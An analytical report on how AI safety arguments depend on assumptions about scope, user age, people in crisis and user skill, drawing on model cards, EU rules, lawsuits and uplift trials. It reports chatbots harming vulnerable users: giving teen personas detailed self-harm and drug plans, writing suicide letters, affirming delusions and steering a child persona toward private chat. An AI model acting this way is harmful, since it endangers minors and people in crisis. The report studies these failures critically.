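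| Autonomy | Only one reply per message, with at most 10 searches | The assistant can't continue without a new message | Test of the limit before each release | Enforced | Errors can build up with nobody watching |
| Sector | Any except hospitals, courts and schools | Customers declare their sector truthfully | A clause in the contract | Believed | The assistant meets hazards that nobody has assessed |
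| Oversight | Only where an employee reads each answer before acting on it | Employees catch at least 80% of serious errors | None yet | Believed | Up to five times as many errors cause harm |
| Model version | Only the version named in the argument | The supplier doesn't change the model under the same name | The same 500 test questions every day | Monitored | Repeat the safety tests |

The oversight row is the weakest. The argument relies on employees to stop four out of five serious errors. If they stop none, the harm rate will be five times as high. The company could test this assumption by planting errors in some answers and counting how many of the errors employees notice. Until then, it could report the harm rate both with and without the employees' help.

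The sector row has a different weakness, which is that nobody has measured how many customers belong to an excluded sector and haven't declared it. The limits for users and purpose together allow 0.5% of conversations to fall outside the scope, but these customers could push the true share well above that while every monitored figure stays within its limit. Checking a sample of customers against a business register would be a simple way to find out.

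### Model cards as scope documents

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, a short document that accompanies a trained model. Their template has a section for intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. Developers now publish such cards, or longer system cards, with many major releases. The cards often contain many test results, but the section on use can be too vague to define which uses are in scope.

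Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, describes the model as "well-suited for users, developers, and enterprises" and lists agentic workflows, complex video reasoning, coding tasks and enterprise workflows as "some" of its use cases. Everyone who uses the model is a user, and the list is open-ended, so no conversation could fall outside this description.

For acceptable use of Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind refers readers to its *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which points to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), and that card points to *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). Reusing old limits is reasonable if someone has checked that they still fit, but readers can't tell from these references whether anyone did. The models also changed between versions. On a test of long software tasks, Google DeepMind reports 65.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 48.6% for its predecessor.

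A model card can also refer readers to the card for a different kind of product. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) is the card for a model that helps robots understand their physical surroundings. For known limitations, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose listed uses are agentic workflows, coding tasks and "multi-week enterprise processes".

Google DeepMind's older *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is more specific. It lists systems the model should not be integrated into, such as those that break the law, compromise security or mislead people. Google's policy on prohibited uses also applies. These exclusions deal with harmful projects. A well-meant tool for deciding which patients a doctor sees first could comply with all of them, but its integrator would still need to know which uses the evidence for the model does not cover.

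Developers can turn vague phrases into testable assumptions. The rewritten versions below are hypothetical, and a developer would have to take the numbers from its own tests. The Flash-Lite phrase comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Wording in the card | Testable assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | "users, developers, and enterprises" | Only people with a business account can reach the model. The sign-in system blocks everyone else. |
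| Gemini 3.7 Flash | "agentic workflows" | The model makes at most 20 tool calls before a person approves the next step. The software enforces the limit. |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "high volume, cost-efficient and low latency tasks" | Customers use the model to sort support messages, and no decision about credit, jobs or benefits depends on the result. Staff check 50 customers each quarter. |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" | No conversation is longer than 30 turns, the longest length tested. The product then starts a new one. |

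The last row begins with a known weakness that the card lists as one of the model's main risks. A tested limit helps an integrator decide how long a conversation may safely run, which the warning alone doesn't do, but it makes the product less convenient for people with long tasks.

### What the EU asks developers to write down

The AI Act makes some of this documentation compulsory. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what the developer of a general-purpose model must tell integrators, including the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, the types of AI system that can include it, the acceptable use policies, and how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. Annex XI covers the technical documentation a developer keeps for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both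 if they meet certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and its transparency chapter combines the two annexes in one form. The form suggests 200 words for intended uses and up to 300 for the types of system that can include the model. In both fields the developer may describe either what it permits (a restrictive statement) or what it restricts (a permissive one), but the form doesn't require it to explain how to treat anything left out. If a developer lists translation and scheduling, an integrator who wants to build a tutor can't tell whether tutoring is outside the scope or just missing from the examples. The form's section on use also has no separate fields for users, languages or human oversight.

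A developer that signs the chapter commits to giving integrators, on request, the further information they need to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. An integrator could list the assumptions in its scope statement that depend on the model and ask for the evidence behind each one. The developer may still protect its trade secrets.

Developers of the most advanced models can also sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which comes much closer to a scope statement. They commit to giving the AI Office a report that describes the model's past and expected use and explains uncertainties and assumptions about use and integration into other systems. The developer must justify why it considers the risks acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. If one of those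 conditions occurs, or if use changes materially, the developer must update the report. If a planned change to the model makes an update necessary, the developer must update the report before releasing the change.

This is essentially the last column of the table for the office assistant, but it applies only to systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A developer could fulfil the commitment without considering job applicants. Integrators may also never see the report. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the chapter for requiring developers to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. Developers may know little about integrators' products. Under the chapter, they are expected to document how other systems include their model only as far as they know.

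### Why small exclusions matter

A scope statement that covers 99.5% of use can still leave out most of the harm. Let q be the out-of-scope share, r_in the rate of harm per conversation inside the scope, and r_out the rate outside it. Then:

Total harm rate = (1 − q) × r_in + q × r_out

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with the office assistant, and 0.5% of them are out of scope. If one in a million of the in-scope conversations leads to harm, that gives about 100 cases. The 500,000 out-of-scope conversations are of kinds that nobody has made safe. If one in 1,000 of them leads to harm, that adds 500 cases, or about five-sixths of the total.

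The two parts are equal when q × r_out = (1 − q) × r_in, so out-of-scope harm is larger whenever:

r_out / r_in > (1 − q) / q

With q at 0.5%, the right-hand side is 0.995 / 0.005, or 199, so out-of-scope conversations cause most of the harm if they are more than 199 times as dangerous as in-scope ones. If q rises to 5%, that threshold falls to 19.

The formula also helps a company choose what to work on.

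| Change | Cases inside the scope | Cases outside the scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Halve r_in | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| Halve q | 100 | 250 | 350 |
| Halve r_out | 100 | 250 | 350 |

Halving r_in would prevent the fewest cases here, although it may seem the most natural project to a company that has spent years improving its assistant on intended uses. Keeping half of the excluded conversations away from the assistant, or making its answers in them half as dangerous, would prevent about five times as many.

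An average can also hide the excluded use that causes the most harm. Suppose nine-tenths of the out-of-scope conversations lead to harm in one of every 100,000, while the remaining tenth involve drug doses and lead to harm in one of every 100. The first group causes 4 or 5 cases of harm and the second causes 500. The company should therefore estimate q and r_out separately for each excluded use, or at least for those with severe consequences.

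Exclusions can make a safety argument look better without making anyone safer. If the assistant had no exclusions, its owner would have to report about six cases per million conversations. If the owner writes "not for medical or hiring decisions" and the other limits in the table, it can report one per million for the remaining uses. All 600 people are still harmed unless the exclusions change what users do or how the assistant responds, so a reviewer should ask for the total as well as the in-scope rate.

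### How many clean tests are enough

Companies often have no record of harm from a use they exclude, but a lack of recorded failures is only weak evidence of safety if they have run few tests. By the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean run. If each test fails with probability p, the chance that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

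(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

For the office assistant, 3,000 tests of excluded uses with no harmful result would support a claim that the harm rate is no higher than one in 1,000, which still allows 500 cases of harm. With 30,000 such tests, the limit falls to 50 cases, and about 15,000 would show that out-of-scope harm is no larger than in-scope harm. Supporting the in-scope rate of one in a million takes 3 million tests without harm, so a company with a limited budget learns more about total harm by running its first few thousand tests outside the scope than inside it.

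The rule has conditions that are easy to break with language models. The tests must resemble real conversations, or the limit applies only to the kind of question testers tend to write. They must also be independent. If a team rewords 30 questions 100 times each, and every version of a question gets the same result, it has 30 tests rather than 3,000, and the limit is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Reviewers also miss failures, and if they recognise only 80%, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

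A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. A team that fixes the fault needs new questions to get back to 3/n, because it has adjusted the assistant to pass the old ones.

A monitored limit needs to allow for sampling error. The office assistant's owner reviews 10,000 conversations a month and allows excluded purposes in at most 0.3% of conversations, which is 30 in a sample of that size. If the reviewers find 30, the true share is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. They can be 95% confident that it is below the limit only if they find 20 or fewer.

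## Assumptions about who the users are: minors and people in crisis

An employer knows how old its staff are, so the office assistant's owner could write "only adult employees" and check a sample of accounts. A public chatbot's owner has no such records, and the safety argument can come to rest on unwritten assumptions about users, because the terms of service set a minimum age and testers choose which users to imitate. If most tests are single questions from a calm user, the results may not apply to someone in crisis or to a longer conversation.

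ChatGPT's terms allow users as young as 13 but require a parent's consent for anyone under 18, according to Nield's *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots*. A 14-year-old can sign up without that consent and go unnoticed. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. It has since begun to publish separate results for under-18s, as described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

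### How many users are minors

About two-thirds of US teenagers have used a chatbot, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*. Nearly one-third use one every day, and ChatGPT is the most popular, according to Pew figures in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). In 2025, Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, found that more than 70% of teenagers turn to chatbots for companionship and half do so regularly, as reported in Republic World's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Teens, Promising a More Age-Appropriate Chatbot*.

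The two surveys probably defined chatbots differently or sampled different groups, because the number of teenagers who use chatbots for companionship can't exceed the number who use them at all. Both surveys also measure the share of teenagers who use chatbots, while a safety argument depends on the share of users who are teenagers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts ChatGPT's users under 18 at about 100 million a week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). By these figures, roughly one user in eight is a minor, although the two counts come from different months.

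### Declaring, predicting and verifying age

The easiest way to learn someone's age is to ask, and US law relies heavily on the answer. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts the data that companies may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent, but its standard is "actual knowledge" of the child's age. According to Transformer, companies may treat a ticked box as sufficient, so the law lets them assume that users are as old as they claim.

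OpenAI added a second method, age prediction, in January 2026. A model estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from how long the account has existed, its usual hours of activity, its usage patterns and the user's stated age. If the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the safer settings, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general topics of conversation as a signal. A prediction can override the stated birth date, and it can change, so an adult's account may later be treated as a teenager's.

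The third method is verification by Persona, an outside company, which asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. A selfie doesn't show a date of birth, so a selfie-only check is another age prediction, based on the user's face instead of their account.

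| Method | What it relies on | How it fails | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The user's honesty | A child enters a false date | Almost none |
| Prediction | Behaviour that differs by age | An adult behaves like a teenager, or the reverse | The company analyses their habits |
| Verification | A face or a document | Someone else takes the selfie, or an adult has no document | They send an image to another company |

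ChatGPT doesn't ask everyone to verify their age. It prompts adults it has mistakenly placed in the teen version, and they have a reason to respond. A 15-year-old placed in the adult version has no reason to appeal, so appeals correct only the first kind of error. OpenAI also stops predicting age once someone has verified an account, so if a parent verifies an account that the whole family uses, the system no longer looks for signs that a child is using it.

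### What the teen version changes

OpenAI began moving users declared or predicted to be minors into ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and expected to finish within two weeks, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*. The chatbot is not supposed to use romantic language, call itself a friend, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also limits graphic violence, dangerous challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours.

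Parents can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations. These controls work only if parent and teenager both agree to link their accounts, and Nield notes that the teenager can unlink them. In a test described in Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. With only four accounts, this result is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, but it shows that a safety argument can't assume every linked parent will be alerted.

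Character.AI, a service where people chat with custom characters, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 but is still running. It expects to have a buyer by late November or early December, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A safety argument that depends on the company's filters, staff and age rules will need to be checked again after a sale, because the new owner may not keep them.

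### What each age error costs

OpenAI's help page says age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times misidentified about 12% of minors as adults. With 100 million minors using the service each week, that would be 12 million people. If the remaining 700 million users were adults in the adult version, minors would make up 12 million of its 712 million users, or about 1.7%. Even a share this small can account for most of the harm, according to the out-of-scope-share formula.

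The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on what the adult version allows. OpenAI had planned an "Adult Mode" with erotic text chats, and its own wellbeing advisers voted unanimously against it, partly because they expected minors to get round the protections. The company postponed the launch indefinitely in March 2026. If it goes ahead, the same 12% error rate will expose children to erotic chats as well as what they can see now. A safety team therefore has to reassess whether an error rate is acceptable when the product adds new content.

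The opposite error, classifying adults as minors, restricts what adults can do. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system was tagging some adults as teenagers, and that they objected to giving up private information to correct the mistake. Correcting it may take a few minutes for an adult with a camera and an identity document, but an adult with neither may be unable to leave the teen version.

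A company can trade one error for the other by changing how certain the system must be before it treats someone as a minor. Suppose a stricter setting finds another 1% of minors but also restricts another 2% of adults. With 100 million minors and 700 million adults, it protects 1 million more minors and restricts 14 million more adults. The change is worthwhile only if:

(cost of missing one minor) / (cost of restricting one adult) > 14

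The percentages are invented, but a company has to make this comparison whenever it chooses a setting. Its safety argument should include both error rates and the reason for the choice. The company could also set different thresholds for different protections. A break reminder barely inconveniences an adult misclassified as a minor, so the system could show one on weak evidence that the user is a minor and require stronger evidence before blocking content the adult wants.

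### Estimates of people in crisis

Age prediction doesn't help an adult who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentages of its weekly users who show signs of such crises. The table applies those percentages to 800 million users and includes the results of the company's automated tests on difficult conversations.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People each week | Share of messages | Acceptable replies: August GPT-5, then October update |
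|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 77%, then 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 27%, then 92% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 50%, then 97% |

The rows can't be added together because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

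To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had outside mental health experts review them, and used them to detect matching conversations in real traffic. Such detection is unreliable for rare events. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.05% of all users as suicidal, there would be 400,000 false cases, a third of the 1.2 million. It could also miss people who hide what they are planning. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find more of the real cases, and it warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

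A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people were in crisis every week, but several times higher if many recovered and others took their place. The estimates date from October 2025, and OpenAI says later measurements may not be comparable with them, so a current safety argument needs new figures and a description of any change in method.

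The test results can't be used to estimate how many people receive unacceptable replies each week. The testers chose conversations in which earlier models had replied poorly, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying 1.2 million people by the 9% of unacceptable replies in the suicide test, which gives 108,000 failures a week, is therefore not a valid estimate. A safety argument needs the failure rate in real traffic, but the company reports only a relative change for it, a 65% fall in unacceptable replies about suicide. The rate after the update would be 3.5% if it was 10% before, but 0.35% if it was 1%.

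Experts don't fully agree on which replies are acceptable, either. When OpenAI asked clinicians to grade more than 1,800 replies, pairs of clinicians reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. These results are better evidence that the model improved than that it reached any particular level of safety.

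### Why long conversations are different

A test with one question and one answer omits the conversations that worry clinicians and families most, in which someone returns to the same subject for hours or weeks. After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, the company acknowledged that some protections could become less reliable in long conversations (The Indian Express, *Why ChatGPT is launching a teen version with stronger safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* adds that the company's classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

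A long conversation is riskier than a short one even if the safeguards don't weaken, because there are more chances to fail. If each of n independent replies fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, that is about 26% over 300 replies. If the safeguards also weaken, so that p rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.5% by the last reply, it is about 59%. Real replies aren't independent, because once one reply accepts a false belief, later replies may build on it. An early failure can therefore make later ones more likely, and testers have to run whole conversations to measure this.

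OpenAI built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say whether that percentage counts replies or conversations. If it counts replies, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 risky messages would have no failures only about 36% of the time at 95% reliability. If it counts conversations, at most one in 20 would contain a failure. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the models should do better in ordinary ones under either reading.

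A crisis can also continue from one conversation to the next. Someone may mention suicide on Monday and ask an apparently harmless question in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI says it is researching ways to respond appropriately across several conversations. A limit on conversation length wouldn't solve this, since the person can start a new chat. A safeguard that uses the earlier message might, but it requires the company to keep a record of what the person said in crisis.

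### Tests from outside the companies

Researchers posing as vulnerable users have found failures that can't be seen from a product's terms of service. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT while posing as 13-year-olds. Republic World reports that ChatGPT typically warned against risky activity but then often gave detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. ChatGPT also wrote suicide letters to parents on request. Many of these answers would have passed a test that only checked for warnings, which is a reason to grade the whole reply.

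In the same year, the non-profit ParentsTogether found that chatbots suggested violence, self-harm or substance use about every five minutes during its tests. Brinsa describes another test, now part of the Character.AI bankruptcy file, in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old. The filter blocked a message in a sexual exchange but did not end the exchange, and the chatbot went on to propose a private chat.

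Advocacy groups ran several of these tests, and a group looking for failures will write prompts that tend to produce them. The results show what can happen to a determined or unlucky teenager, but not how often. OpenAI has also released new models and the teen version since the 2025 tests. Repeating the same prompts on the current product would show whether those failures remain.

### What the lawsuits allege

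Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that he had formed an intense emotional attachment to one of its chatbots. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed. The company had argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the chatbot's speech. The judge let the company assert its users' right but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

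Lawyers disagree about whether the court decided that a chatbot is a product, which matters because product liability law doesn't normally cover services. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. Both could be right if the ruling only allowed the claims to go forward. In early 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal with it, agreed to settle this suit and several brought by other families, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

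In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discussed methods with him and failed to disengage. In February 2026, a San Francisco court grouped the case with 11 others for joint handling. OpenAI disputes the families' allegations and says it has continued to strengthen its safeguards. In its filings in those cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". In October, it took the same position in a different set of cases, telling a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

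The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog by law professors, lists the eight cases in the motion to group them. Only two involve minors. Five concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so perfect age prediction would have identified only two of the five as minors.

The plaintiffs argue that a chatbot's design creates foreseeable risks for minors and people in crisis. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, so it will be hard to call such users unforeseeable from then on. Raine died six months earlier, so his parents will need other evidence of what the company knew.

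Plaintiffs continue to file lawsuits over ChatGPT. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes one by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that two of these concern people who allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis.

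The third concerns Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old. According to his family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, asking about homework, cameras and hiking, and had no history of mental illness. In January 2026 he began asking about Stoic philosophy, and the family alleges that the chatbot led him towards nihilism and presented suicide in harmful ways. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later. The family also alleges that ChatGPT had information showing he was 15. If so, better age prediction wouldn't have helped, because the failure was in how the system used an age it already had. And if his earlier use was as the family describes, no check at sign-up could have identified him as at risk.

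### One version for everyone or separate protections

Some people want companies to separate users by age and protect each group differently. Megan Garcia asked a US Senate subcommittee to require proper age verification so that nobody under 18 could use a chatbot. OpenAI separates users without excluding teenagers, which it says lets it "treat adults like adults". To separate users, a company must find out who they are. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Transformer that every form of age verification invades privacy. Age verification also shuts out people who lack the right documents.

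In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. She thinks US legislators are copying these measures from ineffective social media rules. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. She prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better tools for parents. Her approach avoids checking every user's identity, but parental controls protect only children whose parents use them.

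The alternative is to design a single version for the most vulnerable person who might plausibly use it. This protects adults in crisis and the minors whom age prediction misses, without asking anyone for identification. OpenAI already takes a similar approach by applying its under-18 limits by default to people who use ChatGPT without an account. But extending those limits to everyone would deny hundreds of millions of adults lawful material, such as graphic scenes for a novel. It would also leave the privacy problem for people in crisis, because a system that responds to signs of suicide has to look for them in what people write. Those conversations can also be sold. CBS News notes that Character.AI's privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts in a sale, and a bidder in the bankruptcy sale has offered $10 million for a package that includes them, according to Brinsa.

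A company can choose a different approach for each protection by comparing how much it burdens adults with the harm to the people whom detection misses. Most adults lose nothing when a product refuses to give instructions for self-harm, so that refusal belongs in every version. Some adults want romantic roleplay, so there is a better case for blocking it by age, provided the error rate is low enough.

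On this test, OpenAI's rule against implying feelings or consciousness looks too narrow, because the company announced it only for users under 18. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, an adult who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT told him his love had given the program a soul. A federal judge allowed that suit to continue in April 2026, without deciding whether the allegation is true, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI has since trained its default model not to affirm delusional beliefs, but that protection depends on the model recognising a delusion. Applying the teen rule to everyone would not require the model to identify who is reading.

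## Assumptions about what users can do: novices and experts

Safety arguments also make assumptions about users' skill. An argument about misuse may assume that people who want to cause harm lack the skill to do it, even with the model's help. An argument about advice may assume that users are skilled enough, for example that someone with chest pain knows which symptoms to mention and notices when an answer is wrong. A wrong instruction from the model may make an attacker fail but may hurt a patient who follows it.

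### Testing novices in a laboratory

Developers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected its models to soon be capable of "novice uplift" in biology unless it added protections. Developers had published few tests with human participants by then. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a controlled trial from only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Participants in that trial had up to two days to write a plan and did not have to carry it out.

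*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory work by 153 adults with little or no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked independently on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They received goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The models were the best available in mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used a model.

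Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a modest reduction or more than a doubling. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the trial's results, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

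### What the null result can support

Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 250 people in each group, more than three times the number in each group of the trial.

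The trial supports only the claim that mid-2025 models probably didn't make beginners more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task within eight weeks. It doesn't show that 2026 models give beginners little help, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of those models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, since newer models, practised users and added tools could all increase the effect. The trial also made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. For example, participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

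The trial also couldn't measure whether models encourage more people to try, because Hong and colleagues paid everyone to attend. If twice as many people attempt something and the success rate stays at 5%, the expected number of successes doubles. Even among paid participants, those with models started more of the tasks, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

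Results on computer-based tasks are quite different from those in the laboratory. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with language models also outperformed experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert results. Laboratory work needs manual skills that are hard to learn from text, which may explain much of the difference. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A developer that tests novices only on written problems could therefore overestimate what they can do in a laboratory, although in a misuse argument overestimating their abilities is less dangerous than underestimating them.

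### Novices and experts in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted customers. They are the same model with different safeguards. The card's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend on whom the model could help.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team without one of the few world-leading specialists |
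| Type of weapon | Known | Novel |
| Anthropic's judgement | Treats the model as having this capability | The model doesn't reach the threshold |
| What the argument relies on | Safeguards such as classifiers and access controls | The model's inability to replace rare experts, with added safeguards |

For known weapons, Anthropic no longer relies on novices being unable to use the model's help. It says it can't be fully confident that the model crosses the CB-1 threshold, but as a precaution it treats the model as if it does. This is sensible because wrongly assuming that novices can't use the help could lead to deaths, which is far worse than denying some legitimate users access.

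Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons still depends partly on the model's lack of skill. Anthropic found that the model has few new ideas, has weak strategic judgement and tends to make mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught errors more often, while others carried them forward. These weaknesses would therefore hold back a team without experts more than a team with them.

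This judgement is based partly on ratings from a few people who didn't always agree. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it the lowest possible score. In another exercise, teams of biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This was a defensive exercise with only five teams, but it suggests that a shortage of specialists may not remain much of a barrier.

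A model can also help experts considerably without reaching CB-2. In June, Anthropic judged that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A safety argument that covers only whether a model crossed the threshold would omit this potential uplift.

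Skilled people do attempt misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Experts can make a dangerous request look like ordinary research, and Anthropic cites this concern as a reason for launching Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic therefore didn't have to judge users' skill or intentions, but honest biologists also lost access.

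In cybersecurity, a user may need much less skill because the model can do more of the work itself. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity doesn't mention the user's skill. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, meets the threshold. An argument that such a model is safe because attackers lack technical skill could fail even if they do lack it, because the model could carry out the attack for them.

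### Testing people who ask for medical advice

Patients are safer if they can spot a model's mistakes, so an advice argument has to show that they can, or that they don't need to. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people use medical help from a language model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

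Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two scenarios. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

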